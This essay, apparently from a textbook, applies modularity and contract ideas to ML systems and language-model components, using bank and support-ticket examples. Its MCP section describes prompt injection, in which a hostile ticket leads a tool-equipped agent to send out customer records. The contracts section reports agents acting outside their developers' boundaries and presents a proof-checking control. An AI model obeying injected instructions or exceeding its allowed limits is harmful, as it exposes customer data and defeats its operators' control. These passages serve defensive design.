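Contracts and information hiding work when someone has decided what each part should do and can write it down. Companies usually train a model because nobody can write down what the part should do. For example, a programmer can state exactly what `transfer` should do to two balances, but not which transfers are fraudulent. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe what happens when a learned component joins a large system. The paper reports no measurements and was written when programs rarely called language models, but the mechanism it describes still applies.

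### A model blends its inputs

Suppose a bank trains a model to score transfers for fraud. While the bank replaces its login system, the old and new systems both count each customer's failed logins, and the model uses both counts. The counts are nearly always equal, so training can't determine which one matters, and many methods would give them equal weight. The model might add 5 points to the score for each failure in the old count and 5 for each in the new one.

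A year later someone switches off the old system. The old count drops to zero, and four failed logins now add 20 points to a customer's score instead of 40. If the bank retrains the model without the old count, the weight of the new count rises to 10, even though the new count itself has not changed.

Training sets all of a model's weights together to reduce the total error, so the best value for each weight depends on the others. Sculley and colleagues called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". "Everything" is an exaggeration, since a model may barely use some of its inputs, but engineers have to find out which ones. Sculley and colleagues recommended regularly removing each input in turn and measuring the effect.

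Even correcting an error in a model's input can make its decisions worse. Suppose the bank's currency converter has always recorded foreign transfers at 10 percent below their real value. The model has learned to block those recorded above £900, because they were really worth more than £1,000. When an engineer fixes the converter, the model starts blocking harmless transfers of £950. The engineer may work in another department and not know that the model exists. Sculley and colleagues called an input like this an unstable data dependency. They found that tools for tracing who uses a piece of data were far less common than tools like compilers, which can list the code that calls a function.

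Other people may also come to depend on the model's output. If the fraud scores go into a shared log, the marketing department might start offering credit cards to customers who score under 20. Retraining the model may then catch more fraud but send the credit offers to the wrong people. Sculley and colleagues called such users undeclared consumers and proposed restricting who can read the output. Hyrum's law predicts such users for any module, but they are a bigger problem for a learned model because its owner can hardly improve it without changing its scores.

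A team might also train a second model to adjust the fraud scores for business customers. Improving the first model can then make the adjusted scores worse until the team retrains the second. If the team stacks several corrections, it may be impossible to improve any one model without harming the whole system.

### What a provider documents

Most programs that use a language model send a prompt over the internet to a provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and get text back. Suppose the bank uses a model this way to sort customers' emails into complaints, payment questions and everything else. The provider documents the formats it accepts, how much text the model can take, the price and, often at length, how it intends the model to behave.

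| | `transfer` | The email sorter |
|---|---|---|
| What the caller must supply | Two different accounts and an amount the sender can cover | Text in an accepted format, up to a maximum length |
| What the caller gets | The sender's balance falls by the amount and the receiver's rises by it | Text, often in a format the caller can specify |
| Whether the result is correct | Yes, if the caller met the precondition | No promise |
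| The same request from the same starting point | The same result | Usually no promise |
| When the owner may change the part | At any time, if the contract still holds | When the provider decides, with or without notice |

The bank can require the email sorter to return one of its three labels, but the provider doesn't promise that the label fits the email. Without that postcondition, Meyer's rule for assigning blame doesn't help when a complaint about a stolen card goes to the payments team. The bank sent valid text and the provider returned a valid label, so neither broke the contract.

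Liskov and Wing's rule for replacing modules doesn't help either, because users can prove almost nothing about a model from its provider's documentation, so almost any replacement would satisfy the rule. Beck's reasoning about weak layers implies that many suppliers can meet such a weak promise, which is one reason programmers can often switch models with little new code. But few applications can rely on that promise alone. They depend on how the model behaved when someone tried it, and that behavior can vary in at least four ways.

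### The same request twice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The chance of choosing a token with score *s* is proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the *temperature*. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88 percent chance at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so a caller might expect the same answer every time.

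Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial services, which offered seven models by two routes each. The 70 prompts asked whether public documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Each service received every prompt five times a day on two consecutive days. The verdict on at least one prompt changed in 12 of the 14 services. One requirement was that a study should include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Five identical requests about this requirement to Claude Opus 5.5 on one day returned one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine".

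Most of the services did not apply the temperature of 0 that Suzuki asked for. Eight rejected it, and four accepted it but ignored it. DeepSeek likewise documents that setting the temperature of its reasoning model "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect", as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) used models from six providers at their default temperatures, which it recorded as unknown because the services didn't disclose them.

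In Suzuki's test, only Claude Haiku 4.5 actually ran at temperature 0. Its verdict still changed on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's, a difference that could be chance. The passages it quoted as evidence changed on 11 prompts through one service and on only 1 through the other, which is much less likely to be chance.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why setting the temperature to 0 isn't enough to make a language model give the same output every time. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that most parallel calculations on a chip still give exactly the same result when repeated.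 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, had believed, like many others, that these calculations finish in an unpredictable order and so add up differently each time.

The main thing that changes is the *batch*, the group of requests from different customers that a server processes together to save time. The server's routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the scores for the bank's email depend slightly on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

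Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another. When the company rewrote the routines to split their sums the same way regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this loss of speed may be why engineers mostly use such routines for debugging and verification rather than for serving customers.

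Suzuki's results support the explanation. Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4, on one machine and sent it the 70 prompts from eight senders at once. With routines that don't depend on the batch, all 350 outputs were identical to those produced one request at a time. With the ordinary routines, the text varied on 58 of the prompts and the verdict on 5.

Batching isn't the only cause. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), answers diverged even when the server handled one request at a time, because it sometimes reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt. When Suzuki moved a complete document-checking system to a different model of chip, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. This is a leak, like the slow database query, because someone who wants to reproduce a verdict has to know which chip produced it.

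Averages are much steadier than single answers. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), each model's overall score on a set of exam questions varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over five runs. A bank that uses a model to count its complaints each month can probably tolerate this variation, but it matters more to a customer whose complaint went to the wrong team.

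### Small changes of wording

Two prompts that mean the same thing are different inputs to the model, because every token in the prompt can affect the scores. The model may therefore give them different answers, whereas Spolsky's two database queries returned the same rows.

The effect of a wording change is hard to measure without also measuring how much the answer varies when the wording stays the same. *LLMbench* (2026) includes a small demonstration with one prompt. Adding "Please" produced an answer that overlapped with the original answer by 35 percent, adding a full stop gave 33 percent, and turning the prompt into a question gave 38 percent. It seems unlikely that a full stop matters more than rephrasing the whole request, so much of the difference was probably ordinary variation between runs.

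A better experiment repeats every wording many times. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) sent each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times unchanged, and five variants of each question 30 times each. If answers differ more between variants than among repeats of the same wording, the wording itself affects the answers.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating the exact same prompt at temperature 0 gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o mini and less than a tenth of the time for a small Llama model. Altering the prompts markedly increased the variation. Both models are old by now, and a different output may still be correct.

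When questions have a right answer, results can vary little between repeated runs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice on 6,596 wordings of 902 maths questions. Between the two runs, answers to 1.2 to 2.3 percent of the wordings changed from right to wrong or the reverse. If rewording a maths question changes the outcome much more often than that, chance is a poor explanation.

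### Instructions that conflict

Programs that use a language model often put a long fixed text, the *system prompt*, before each user's request, and different people add to it over time. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, into 56 blocks and found 21 places where blocks interfered with one another. Four were direct contradictions. A general section told the model to "ALWAYS" use a to-do list, while the instructions for saving finished code told it "NEVER" to. In 13 others, the same rule appeared in two or three places in slightly different words, so someone who edited one copy and missed the rest could create a new contradiction.

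A compiler rejects a program that defines the same function in two incompatible ways, but a language model given conflicting instructions produces an answer without warning of the conflict. Any block of instructions can affect any answer, much as any part of a program can change a global variable. The 56 blocks make 1,540 pairs that could conflict, and a 57th block would add 56 more. Mason thought that simple automatic checks could have found 20 of the 21 problems.

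Dividing the prompt into modules doesn't remove the problem. Programmers assemble the prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent tool, from separate pieces. One feature lets users save lasting preferences. Another condenses a long conversation into a summary with fixed fields, none of them for saved preferences, and that summary becomes the model's only memory of the conversation. Mason concluded that the model was bound to lose the preferences, although each piece did its job correctly. As in Garlan's Aesop project, the fault was in the assumptions built into each part about the rest.

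Mason read the prompts but did not run the tools, so the study can't show how often these conflicts change what a tool does. One person did all the labelling, and companies revise these prompts often. Language models produced 152 further findings, but nobody recorded whether each one was correct. In October 2026, Mason withdrew an earlier claim that people had reviewed them all.

### The same name, a different model

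A program calls a model by name, and the provider decides which version that name refers to. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, about what tossing a coin would achieve. GPT-3.5 got better at the same task over the same months. They also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which may explain several of the changes.

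The problem continued after 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

Some providers also offer dated versions, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which callers might expect to stay the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this one in September 2025 and again exactly a year later. The model read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied within a round. Each round had 5,400 requests, and the prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years. Both times, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua got more money than those from less famous universities,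 but the gap was about a fifth smaller the second time.

Facchini tested one model on one task and did not find out what had changed. The provider might have altered the default settings, the safety filters or the hardware. Facchini also didn't record which model had answered in the first round, and formed the hypothesis after collecting both sets of data. But the number of requests makes ordinary variation an unlikely explanation.

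Of the other three models from 2025, providers had retired two, and the third was no longer on the service Facchini had used to reach it. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but in both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. A programmer who distrusts a new version of a library can keep using the old one, but can't do the same with a provider's model that a program calls over the internet.

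### Errors over many steps

Under Hoare's rule of composition, a chain of correct programs is correct if their contracts fit together. When each step succeeds only some of the time, the chain becomes less reliable as steps are added. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10) and a twenty-step chain about 36 percent. Each step would need to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time for a twenty-step chain to succeed 95 percent of the time.

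This matters most for *agents*, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another, such as searching a database or sending a reply. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that may respond to the same message by asking a question, checking the account or passing the case to a person. Each action changes the model's next input, so one different token early on can lead to a different decision about a refund.

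The calculation assumes that every failure is final. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the program notices each failure and retries the step once, a step fails only once in 400 times, provided the two attempts are independent. Twenty steps then succeed about 95 percent of the time. TCP gets the same benefit by resending lost packets. Without retries, an agent with the same success rate per step would complete a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts. Coding agents do finish tasks of that length, presumably because their steps fail less often and because a failed test or an error message shows what needs fixing. But a wrong label on an email looks just like a right one, so nothing prompts a retry.

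Failures that come from one shared model are not independent. Suppose the model misreads 5 percent of emails because of how their writers express themselves, and it misreads those same emails at every step. A ten-step process then succeeds for 95 percent of emails, not the 60 percent expected if errors were independent. Assuming independence also greatly overstates how many errors the model would catch when checking its own labels. If the bank uses the same model as a checker, independent errors would let only 1 wrong label in 20 through, or 1 email in 400. If the model misreads the same emails when it checks them, every wrong label gets through.

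Sculley and colleagues made a similar point about combining several models. If three models each mislabel 5 percent of emails and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 0.7 percent. If the bank replaces them with three better models that all mislabel the same 3 percent, the vote is wrong on 3 percent, about four times as often.

Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. Facchini tested models from five providers, and in all 16 runs they gave more money to founders from famous universities. This preference may not be an error, but it shows that models from different companies can share a tendency, which Facchini attributes to similar training data.

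### People and physical parts

One reply is that no part of a large system comes with a complete guarantee. Two clerks may sort the same email differently, and the same clerk may sort it differently on Friday than on Monday. Suppliers misunderstand specifications, as the maker of the Jeep's wipers did, and some processors miscalculate. Engineers still build dependable systems from such parts by measuring how often a part fails and arranging for something else to catch the failures.

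A part without a full contract can still be useful, because a success rate is a kind of promise, and the bank can measure it for itself. In some ways this is easier with a model than with a person, since no employer could give a clerk 5,400 test cases in a day. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines can also keep the version it tested. Suzuki's copy of Gemma 4 gave identical output every time across 700 requests over two days, though a model this consistent will also repeat its mistakes.

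The comparison is weaker for the conditions under which a part works. The maker of a bolt can state the load it will bear, so an engineer can tell whether a new design exceeds that load. The bank can measure its model's success on last year's emails, but it has no comparable way to tell whether a new kind of email falls outside what it tested. Ten copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas ten clerks will make different ones and some will notice the others' errors.

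Correcting a model also differs from correcting a person. A manager can tell a clerk once that emails about stolen cards are urgent, and a competent clerk will remember it without getting worse at sorting payment questions. A model called over the internet normally keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the bank has to add the correction to the prompt, where it may make the model missort emails it used to get right.

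## Building a system around a language model

Suppose a software company uses a language model to read customers' support tickets. For each ticket, the model writes a short summary for the on-call engineer and assigns a severity: P1 for an emergency, P2 for a serious problem and P3 for anything that can wait. The model's provider doesn't guarantee that the summary will be good or the severity right, so the company has to work out what the rest of its software can rely on.

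### Separating the task from the prompt

The first version of a prompt is often a sentence or two typed into a chat window. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to summarise a ticket concisely and without apologising. Someone reads one reply, likes it and pastes the prompt into the program. Nothing records what the prompt has to achieve, so nobody can tell later whether a new wording is better.

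By Parnas's rule, the rest of the program should know only that a ticket goes in and a summary and a severity come out. The wording of the prompt and the choice of model are likely to change, so the module should hide them. Two tools help hide them. In DSPy, a framework for programs that call language models, the programmer declares a step's inputs and outputs in a *signature*, and DSPy produces the prompt's wording. In BAML, a small language for the same purpose, the programmer declares a function with a typed result. For the tickets, the result has a text field and a severity field that can hold only P1, P2 or P3. The company can then switch models without changing the code that files the tickets.

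This specifies no more than the type signature of `transfer` did. Dingler recommends storing a fuller specification with the prompt. In the paper's example, the summary must have at most 80 tokens, and the severity must agree with the company's written rules on at least 97 percent of a set of test tickets. The specification also has a version number and an owner. Dingler recounts that in May 2025 one unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring reviews of changes to them.

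Given a specification and some rated tickets, software can search for a better-worded instruction. Dingler tried this on eight tickets. The first instruction produced six correct ratings. A model then rewrote the instruction based on the failures, and the best version produced seven. One extra ticket is hardly evidence of an improvement. The winning instruction also included some of the model's deliberation and broke off in the middle of a guideline, but the software used it anyway because nothing checked its form.

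### Enforcing the form

The code that files the tickets needs replies in a fixed form. Programmers usually choose JSON, a text format for labelled data, and write a *schema* that lists the fields and the values each may hold.

*Constrained decoding* is one way to enforce a schema. Before the model chooses each token, the software rules out every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) compares two versions, one that converts the schema into a table of permitted next steps and one that compiles it into a grammar.

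The rescaling can distort the answer. Suppose a ticket reports that a whole company is locked out, and the model would start its reply with "The" 90 percent of the time, P2 6 percent, P1 3 percent and P3 1 percent. If the schema puts the severity first, only the last three remain, and P2 now has a 60 percent chance. Without the schema, the model might have written "The whole company is locked out" and then chosen P1. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits Reddy and colleagues with showing that the distortion depends on how much probability the permitted tokens had before the rescaling, which is 10 percent in this example. It also cites Jaideep Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (2026) for the finding that, in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, a strict schema made every output valid but lowered accuracy. Putting the summary before the severity should help, because the model then describes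 the problem before rating it.

The other way is to let the model write freely and fix the reply afterwards, as BAML does. It can turn "severity: p1" into P1, and if a reply is beyond repair, the program can ask the model again. This doesn't interfere with the model's reasoning and needs no special feature from the provider, but a repair is a guess about what the reply meant.

Neither method makes the severity correct. Say a customer writes that nobody in the warehouse has been able to print a shipping label since the morning, and the model returns the summary "Customer asks about printing labels" with severity P3. This answer fits the schema, but the severity is wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured form and correctness separately on a benchmark that requires a model to call the right function with the right arguments. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already produced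 valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. Ray recommends reporting the rate of answers that are valid but wrong. This is the most important number for the ticket software, because these answers go straight into the queue.

### Checking the result

By the end-to-end argument, the company needs to check the finished result, however careful the earlier steps are. This is easy for some tasks. If a model writes code, a compiler and tests can reject bad attempts. If it writes a proof in a formal language, a small program can check each step, even if finding the proof took a long search. The model can then fail many times without harm, as long as someone has correctly stated what the code must do or what the proof must establish.

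No program can decide whether a ticket is an emergency or whether a summary has left out the important part. A person can, but only by reading the ticket, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A second model can check the output, but it may make the same errors as the first, so the company has to compare its judgments with people's before relying on it. Dingler cites Air Canada, whose support chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline to that policy.

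Engineers will catch some misclassified tickets as they work. An engineer who opens a P1 ticket and finds a trivial question will lower its severity, and the company can count these corrections. But an emergency marked P3 may sit unread until the customer calls, so the company should also have someone read a random sample of the P3 tickets.

### A promise with a number in it

When nobody can check every result, the company can still promise a failure rate. A ticket counts as a failure if its assigned severity differs from the one an experienced engineer would give. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random tickets contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 percent, this chance first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. A component that fails at least 1 percent of the time would therefore get through 299 tickets without a failure at most one time in twenty. So 299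 tickets without a failure support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tickets needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% fail | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% fail | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% fail | 2,995 |

At two minutes per ticket, an engineer needs ten hours to rate the tickets in the second row and a hundred for the third. The test is also hard to pass, since a component that fails only 0.5 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 tickets without a failure. A team can allow for one failure by using 473 tickets, but it has to decide this before it starts.

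The promise covers the average ticket, but the company may care mainly about missed emergencies. If 2 percent of tickets are P1, collecting 299 of them means going through about 15,000 tickets. Dingler's example specification has a test set of 114 tickets and allows three wrong severities. At the same level of confidence, a system that gets three wrong could have a true failure rate of nearly 7 percent.

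The calculation also assumes that the test tickets are a random sample of those the component will receive. Suppose the company launches a new product that soon accounts for 5 percent of tickets, and the model misrates a fifth of them. That adds one percentage point to the failure rate, and the old sample contains no such tickets. Changing the model or the prompt matters more, because the 299 results then describe a component the company no longer uses, and nothing limits how differently the new one may behave. If a team keeps rewording its prompt until all 299 tickets pass, the result is also weaker evidence, because the team has fitted the prompt to those tickets and needs new ones for the final test.

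Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat, but a provider charges for every call to its model. Dingler argues that teams neglect tests that call a model because they can see the bill but not what they gain from the tests.

### Release gates for model updates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a routine for deciding whether to accept a new version of a model. The company using the model writes *production contracts*, which set measurable limits on how the model may behave, and groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A *compatibility gate* then compares each group's results with its limit and blocks the update pending review if any group falls short.

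The grouping matters because an average can hide a serious regression. Suppose a set of 1,000 tickets includes 20 emergencies. A new model that corrects 30 mistakes on minor tickets but misses 10 more emergencies would raise overall accuracy by two percentage points, yet it would fail the gate for emergencies.

To test the idea, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts covering login code, data validation and structured output, and ran each one by hand three to five times on seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Login and database functions stayed stable from model to model, while tasks that required JSON varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the Python the prompt specified, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Changes like these would break a program that expects an exact format. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next day.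 The researchers took this as a sign that the provider had changed something without notice.

Ordinary variation could explain that last result equally well. Even five clean runs of a prompt rule out only failure rates above about 45 percent. The researchers call the trial exploratory and say they chose their thresholds by intuition. The trial supports the claim that separate groups of tests can catch regressions that an average would miss, but it doesn't show how many tests a gate needs or how often a gate would block a harmless update.

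A gate also works only if the company decides when to switch. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, although the interface had not changed. A customer could not have blocked this. The company therefore has to repeat its tests on a schedule as well as before each planned update, and it needs a fallback, such as sending every ticket to a person.

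Dingler's paper includes a table that looks like the result of such a gate. When the ticket component moves to a newer model, agreement with the severity rules falls from 97.4 to 91.2 percent, and nine P1 tickets come out as P2. The table is almost certainly an illustration, because the models are called "model-2026-03" and "model-2026-06" and the paper describes no run behind the figures, though it does describe the eight-ticket experiment as real. The table also gives 99.8 percent as the share of valid outputs on the 114 tickets, but 113 out of 114 is 99.1 percent and the next possible value is 100. The table is a useful template for a report because it shows the direction of the errors as well as their number, but it isn't evidence about how much real models change.

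### A common interface for tools

The ticket component would be more useful if it could look up the customer's account. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way to connect language models to such tools. An application that uses a model, called the host, connects to small programs called servers that each offer some tools. As *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) points out, a shared protocol leaves far fewer separate connections to build, as IP does on the internet. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) calls MCP the industry's "current proxy for a narrow waist".

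| Question | What MCP specifies |
|---|---|
| Which tools are there? | The server returns a list with names and parameters |
| How does the host call one? | With a JSON message in a fixed form |
| How does a client prove its right to connect? | Through set procedures based on existing web standards |
| What does the tool do? | Only how the server describes it |
| Does it delete data? Is it safe to repeat? | Optional hints, which may be false |
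| Must a person approve a call? | A recommendation, not a requirement |

The fourth row shows a limit on how much the shared protocol helps modularity. Two ticket databases might each offer a tool called `search`, one covering only titles and the other the full text. The host can connect to either without new code, but by Liskov and Wing's rule neither can safely replace the other. MCP also specifies little about how several agents should interact, as *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) points out.

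The July 2026 version made the common layer simpler. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, servers no longer have to keep a session open with each client. Every request includes all the information needed to handle it, so any copy of a server can answer. A tool that has to remember something returns a label, and the model passes it back on the next call. Three older features are being phased out, with at least twelve months' notice. These changes follow Beck's advice to keep a common layer weak, and they move work to the endpoints, much as the internet does.

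It is too early to say whether MCP will last as IP has. The blog reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the official toolkits, but automated systems may download the same toolkit many times. MCP hasn't hardened, since its designers can still make incompatible changes. That freedom helps them but causes problems for anyone who relied on sessions. Requests now carry the name of the tool in a header, so that machines between client and server can direct and authorise traffic without reading the message. Those machines may come to depend on the header, as middleboxes did on TCP's labels, and that could make later changes to the protocol harder.

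The hints in the table deserve little weight, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as a post on the Model Context Protocol blog acknowledged in March 2026. The post distinguishes hints from contracts as Meyer might have: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." A guarantee has to come from network controls or from isolating the program.

The post also explains why judging tools one at a time isn't enough, since tools that are harmless alone may be dangerous in the same session. Strangers write support tickets, and the model may mistake instructions in a ticket for the company's own. If the component can also read customer records and send email, a hostile ticket could cause it to send those records out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A sensible division gives the summariser the text of the ticket and no tools. A hostile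 ticket can then directly cause nothing worse than a misleading summary or the wrong severity.

The protocol can't impose such choices. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the specification leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to the programs it connects. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the American intelligence agency, likewise says that security depends on careful implementation, clearer specifications and tools for validation.

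For *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 3,282 bug reports from 279 public projects that provide MCP servers, and identified 407 that concerned MCP itself. Nearly 88 percent of the faults they labelled lay between a server and either its tools, the host or the computer it runs on. Only 5 percent were ordinary programming errors. Some servers, for example, printed their log messages into the channel that carries the protocol's messages, and the host failed when it tried to read them. As with Garlan's event loops, each program could work by itself and still make an assumption that the other didn't share.

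They also surveyed 41 people who work with MCP, and two-thirds had run into faults in how a tool's response is handled, such as output too long for the model to take in. A call can succeed and still return something the next part can't use. Faults involving the language model probably make up a larger share than the bug reports suggest, because the study looked only at server projects. Only 17 reports involved the model, but more than half of the people surveyed had run into such faults.

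### Contracts that software enforces

In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both reported that AI agents had acted that year outside boundaries their developers had relied on. An instruction in a prompt can't prevent this, because it is only more text for the model to take into account. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose that an agent must prove, before each action, that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

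Suppose the ticket agent may also pay refunds, and the contract limits them to £2,000 in total, including a fee of up to £5 per refund. The agent has already committed £1,600 and tries to refund another £300. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, namely that no possible outcome of this payment takes the total over £2,000. The total can reach at most £1,905, so a proof exists and the payment goes ahead. If the agent then tries to refund another £100, the total could reach £2,010, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the payment. Nobody had to set a limit for each payment in advance or understand why the agent chose these amounts.

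Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout, whatever the agent requests and even if it is malicious. The theorem rests on assumptions about everything except the agent:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The description of each tool covers everything the tool can do.
3. The contract starts in a state that satisfies its conditions, and the Airlock's own automatic steps preserve them.
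4. The Airlock runs as specified, and the agent has no other way to act on what the contract protects.

Protecting the company's actual money depends on two more assumptions, that the Airlock's records match the world and that the conditions capture what the company wants. If the payment service charges £20 when its description gives a maximum of £5, the company may overspend even if every proof is valid. Engineers can use these assumptions as a checklist, as they do with seL4's.

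Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested the system in practice, so it is unclear how often agents would find the proofs they need in time, or what this would cost. The agents would also need contracts that specify the right requirements. The researchers give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates.

Some conditions, such as a ticket's severity, have no formula. For these, the parties choose an *expert* in advance, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and treat its verdict as true. The Airlock could then guarantee that the agent never closes a ticket recorded as P1 without an engineer's approval. The expert could still misjudge a ticket's severity, so the company would have to measure its failure rate on a few hundred tickets.

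## Looking for modules inside a trained network

The bank in the earlier examples could test its email sorter only from outside, by sending it emails and counting the wrong labels. If the model had modules inside it, an engineer might find the module that recognises complaints and repair it without disturbing the rest. Nobody designed such modules, but Simon thought that many undesigned systems are nearly decomposable, so researchers have looked for this property in trained networks.

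A neural network consists of *neurons*, simple units that each hold a number. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from other neurons by *weights*, which are set during training, then adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, in a looser sense than Dijkstra's.

### Scoring a cut

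Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned a network's weights into a graph. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if there is a weight between them. The strength of the line is the size of the weight, whether positive or negative. They then split the neurons into *k* groups and scored the split by its *normalised cut*:

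*W*₁/*V*₁ + *W*₂/*V*₂ + … + *W*ₖ/*V*ₖ

For each group, *W* is the total strength of the lines that leave it. *V* is the sum of the strengths of all the lines at each of the group's neurons, so a line inside the group counts twice. A low score means the lines are strong inside the groups and weak between them.

The same formula applies to the building with two rooms of two cubicles each. When the wall insulates well, each room has one inside link of 1 and four outside links of 0.01 each, so its share is 0.04/2.04 and the two rooms together score about 0.04. With the flimsy wall, they score 1. Grouping A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 in the well-insulated building scores 1.98, close to the maximum of 2 for two groups.

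Any graph with some strong connections and many weak ones will split a little by chance, so the researchers compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within every layer. Each copy has the same weights in a different arrangement.

The first tests appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced. They used networks with four layers of 256 neurons, trained to classify small images and then *pruned* by deleting weights until only a tenth remained. An algorithm split each network's neurons into four groups, and the researchers compared the network's score with those of 320 shuffled copies. They also trained some networks with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

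| Images | Networks that beat all 320 copies | The same, with dropout | Average score without dropout | Average score of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

Five of the ten networks trained on photographs without dropout were less clustered than any of their copies. Even the clothes networks were far from modular. Their score of about 2, with four groups, means that roughly half of each group's link strength leads outside it. The paper called the networks "still rather monolithic".

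The clusters seem to come from learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels failed to learn them and were no more clustered than their copies. When the random set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks that memorised it were more clustered than their copies.

The 2021 paper used twelve groups and larger networks. Six networks trained by others on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 usually wasn't, unless its training included both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues also trained networks to look at two digits side by side in one image and give the last digit of their sum. These networks were more clustered, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and had to name it. This fits the idea that clusters form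 when parts of a task can run separately.

But a cluster may not do any job a person would recognise. The graph contains only the weights, so it can't show what the neurons in a cluster compute together.

### Does each function have its own weights?

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead chose a function first and then looked for the weights that perform it. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned a *mask*, which keeps or deletes each weight. They trained the mask to delete as many weights as possible while the network still performed well on one chosen task. The remaining weights were the candidate module for that task.

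Researchers checked whether a trained network uses different weights for different functions and the same weights each time it performs the same function.

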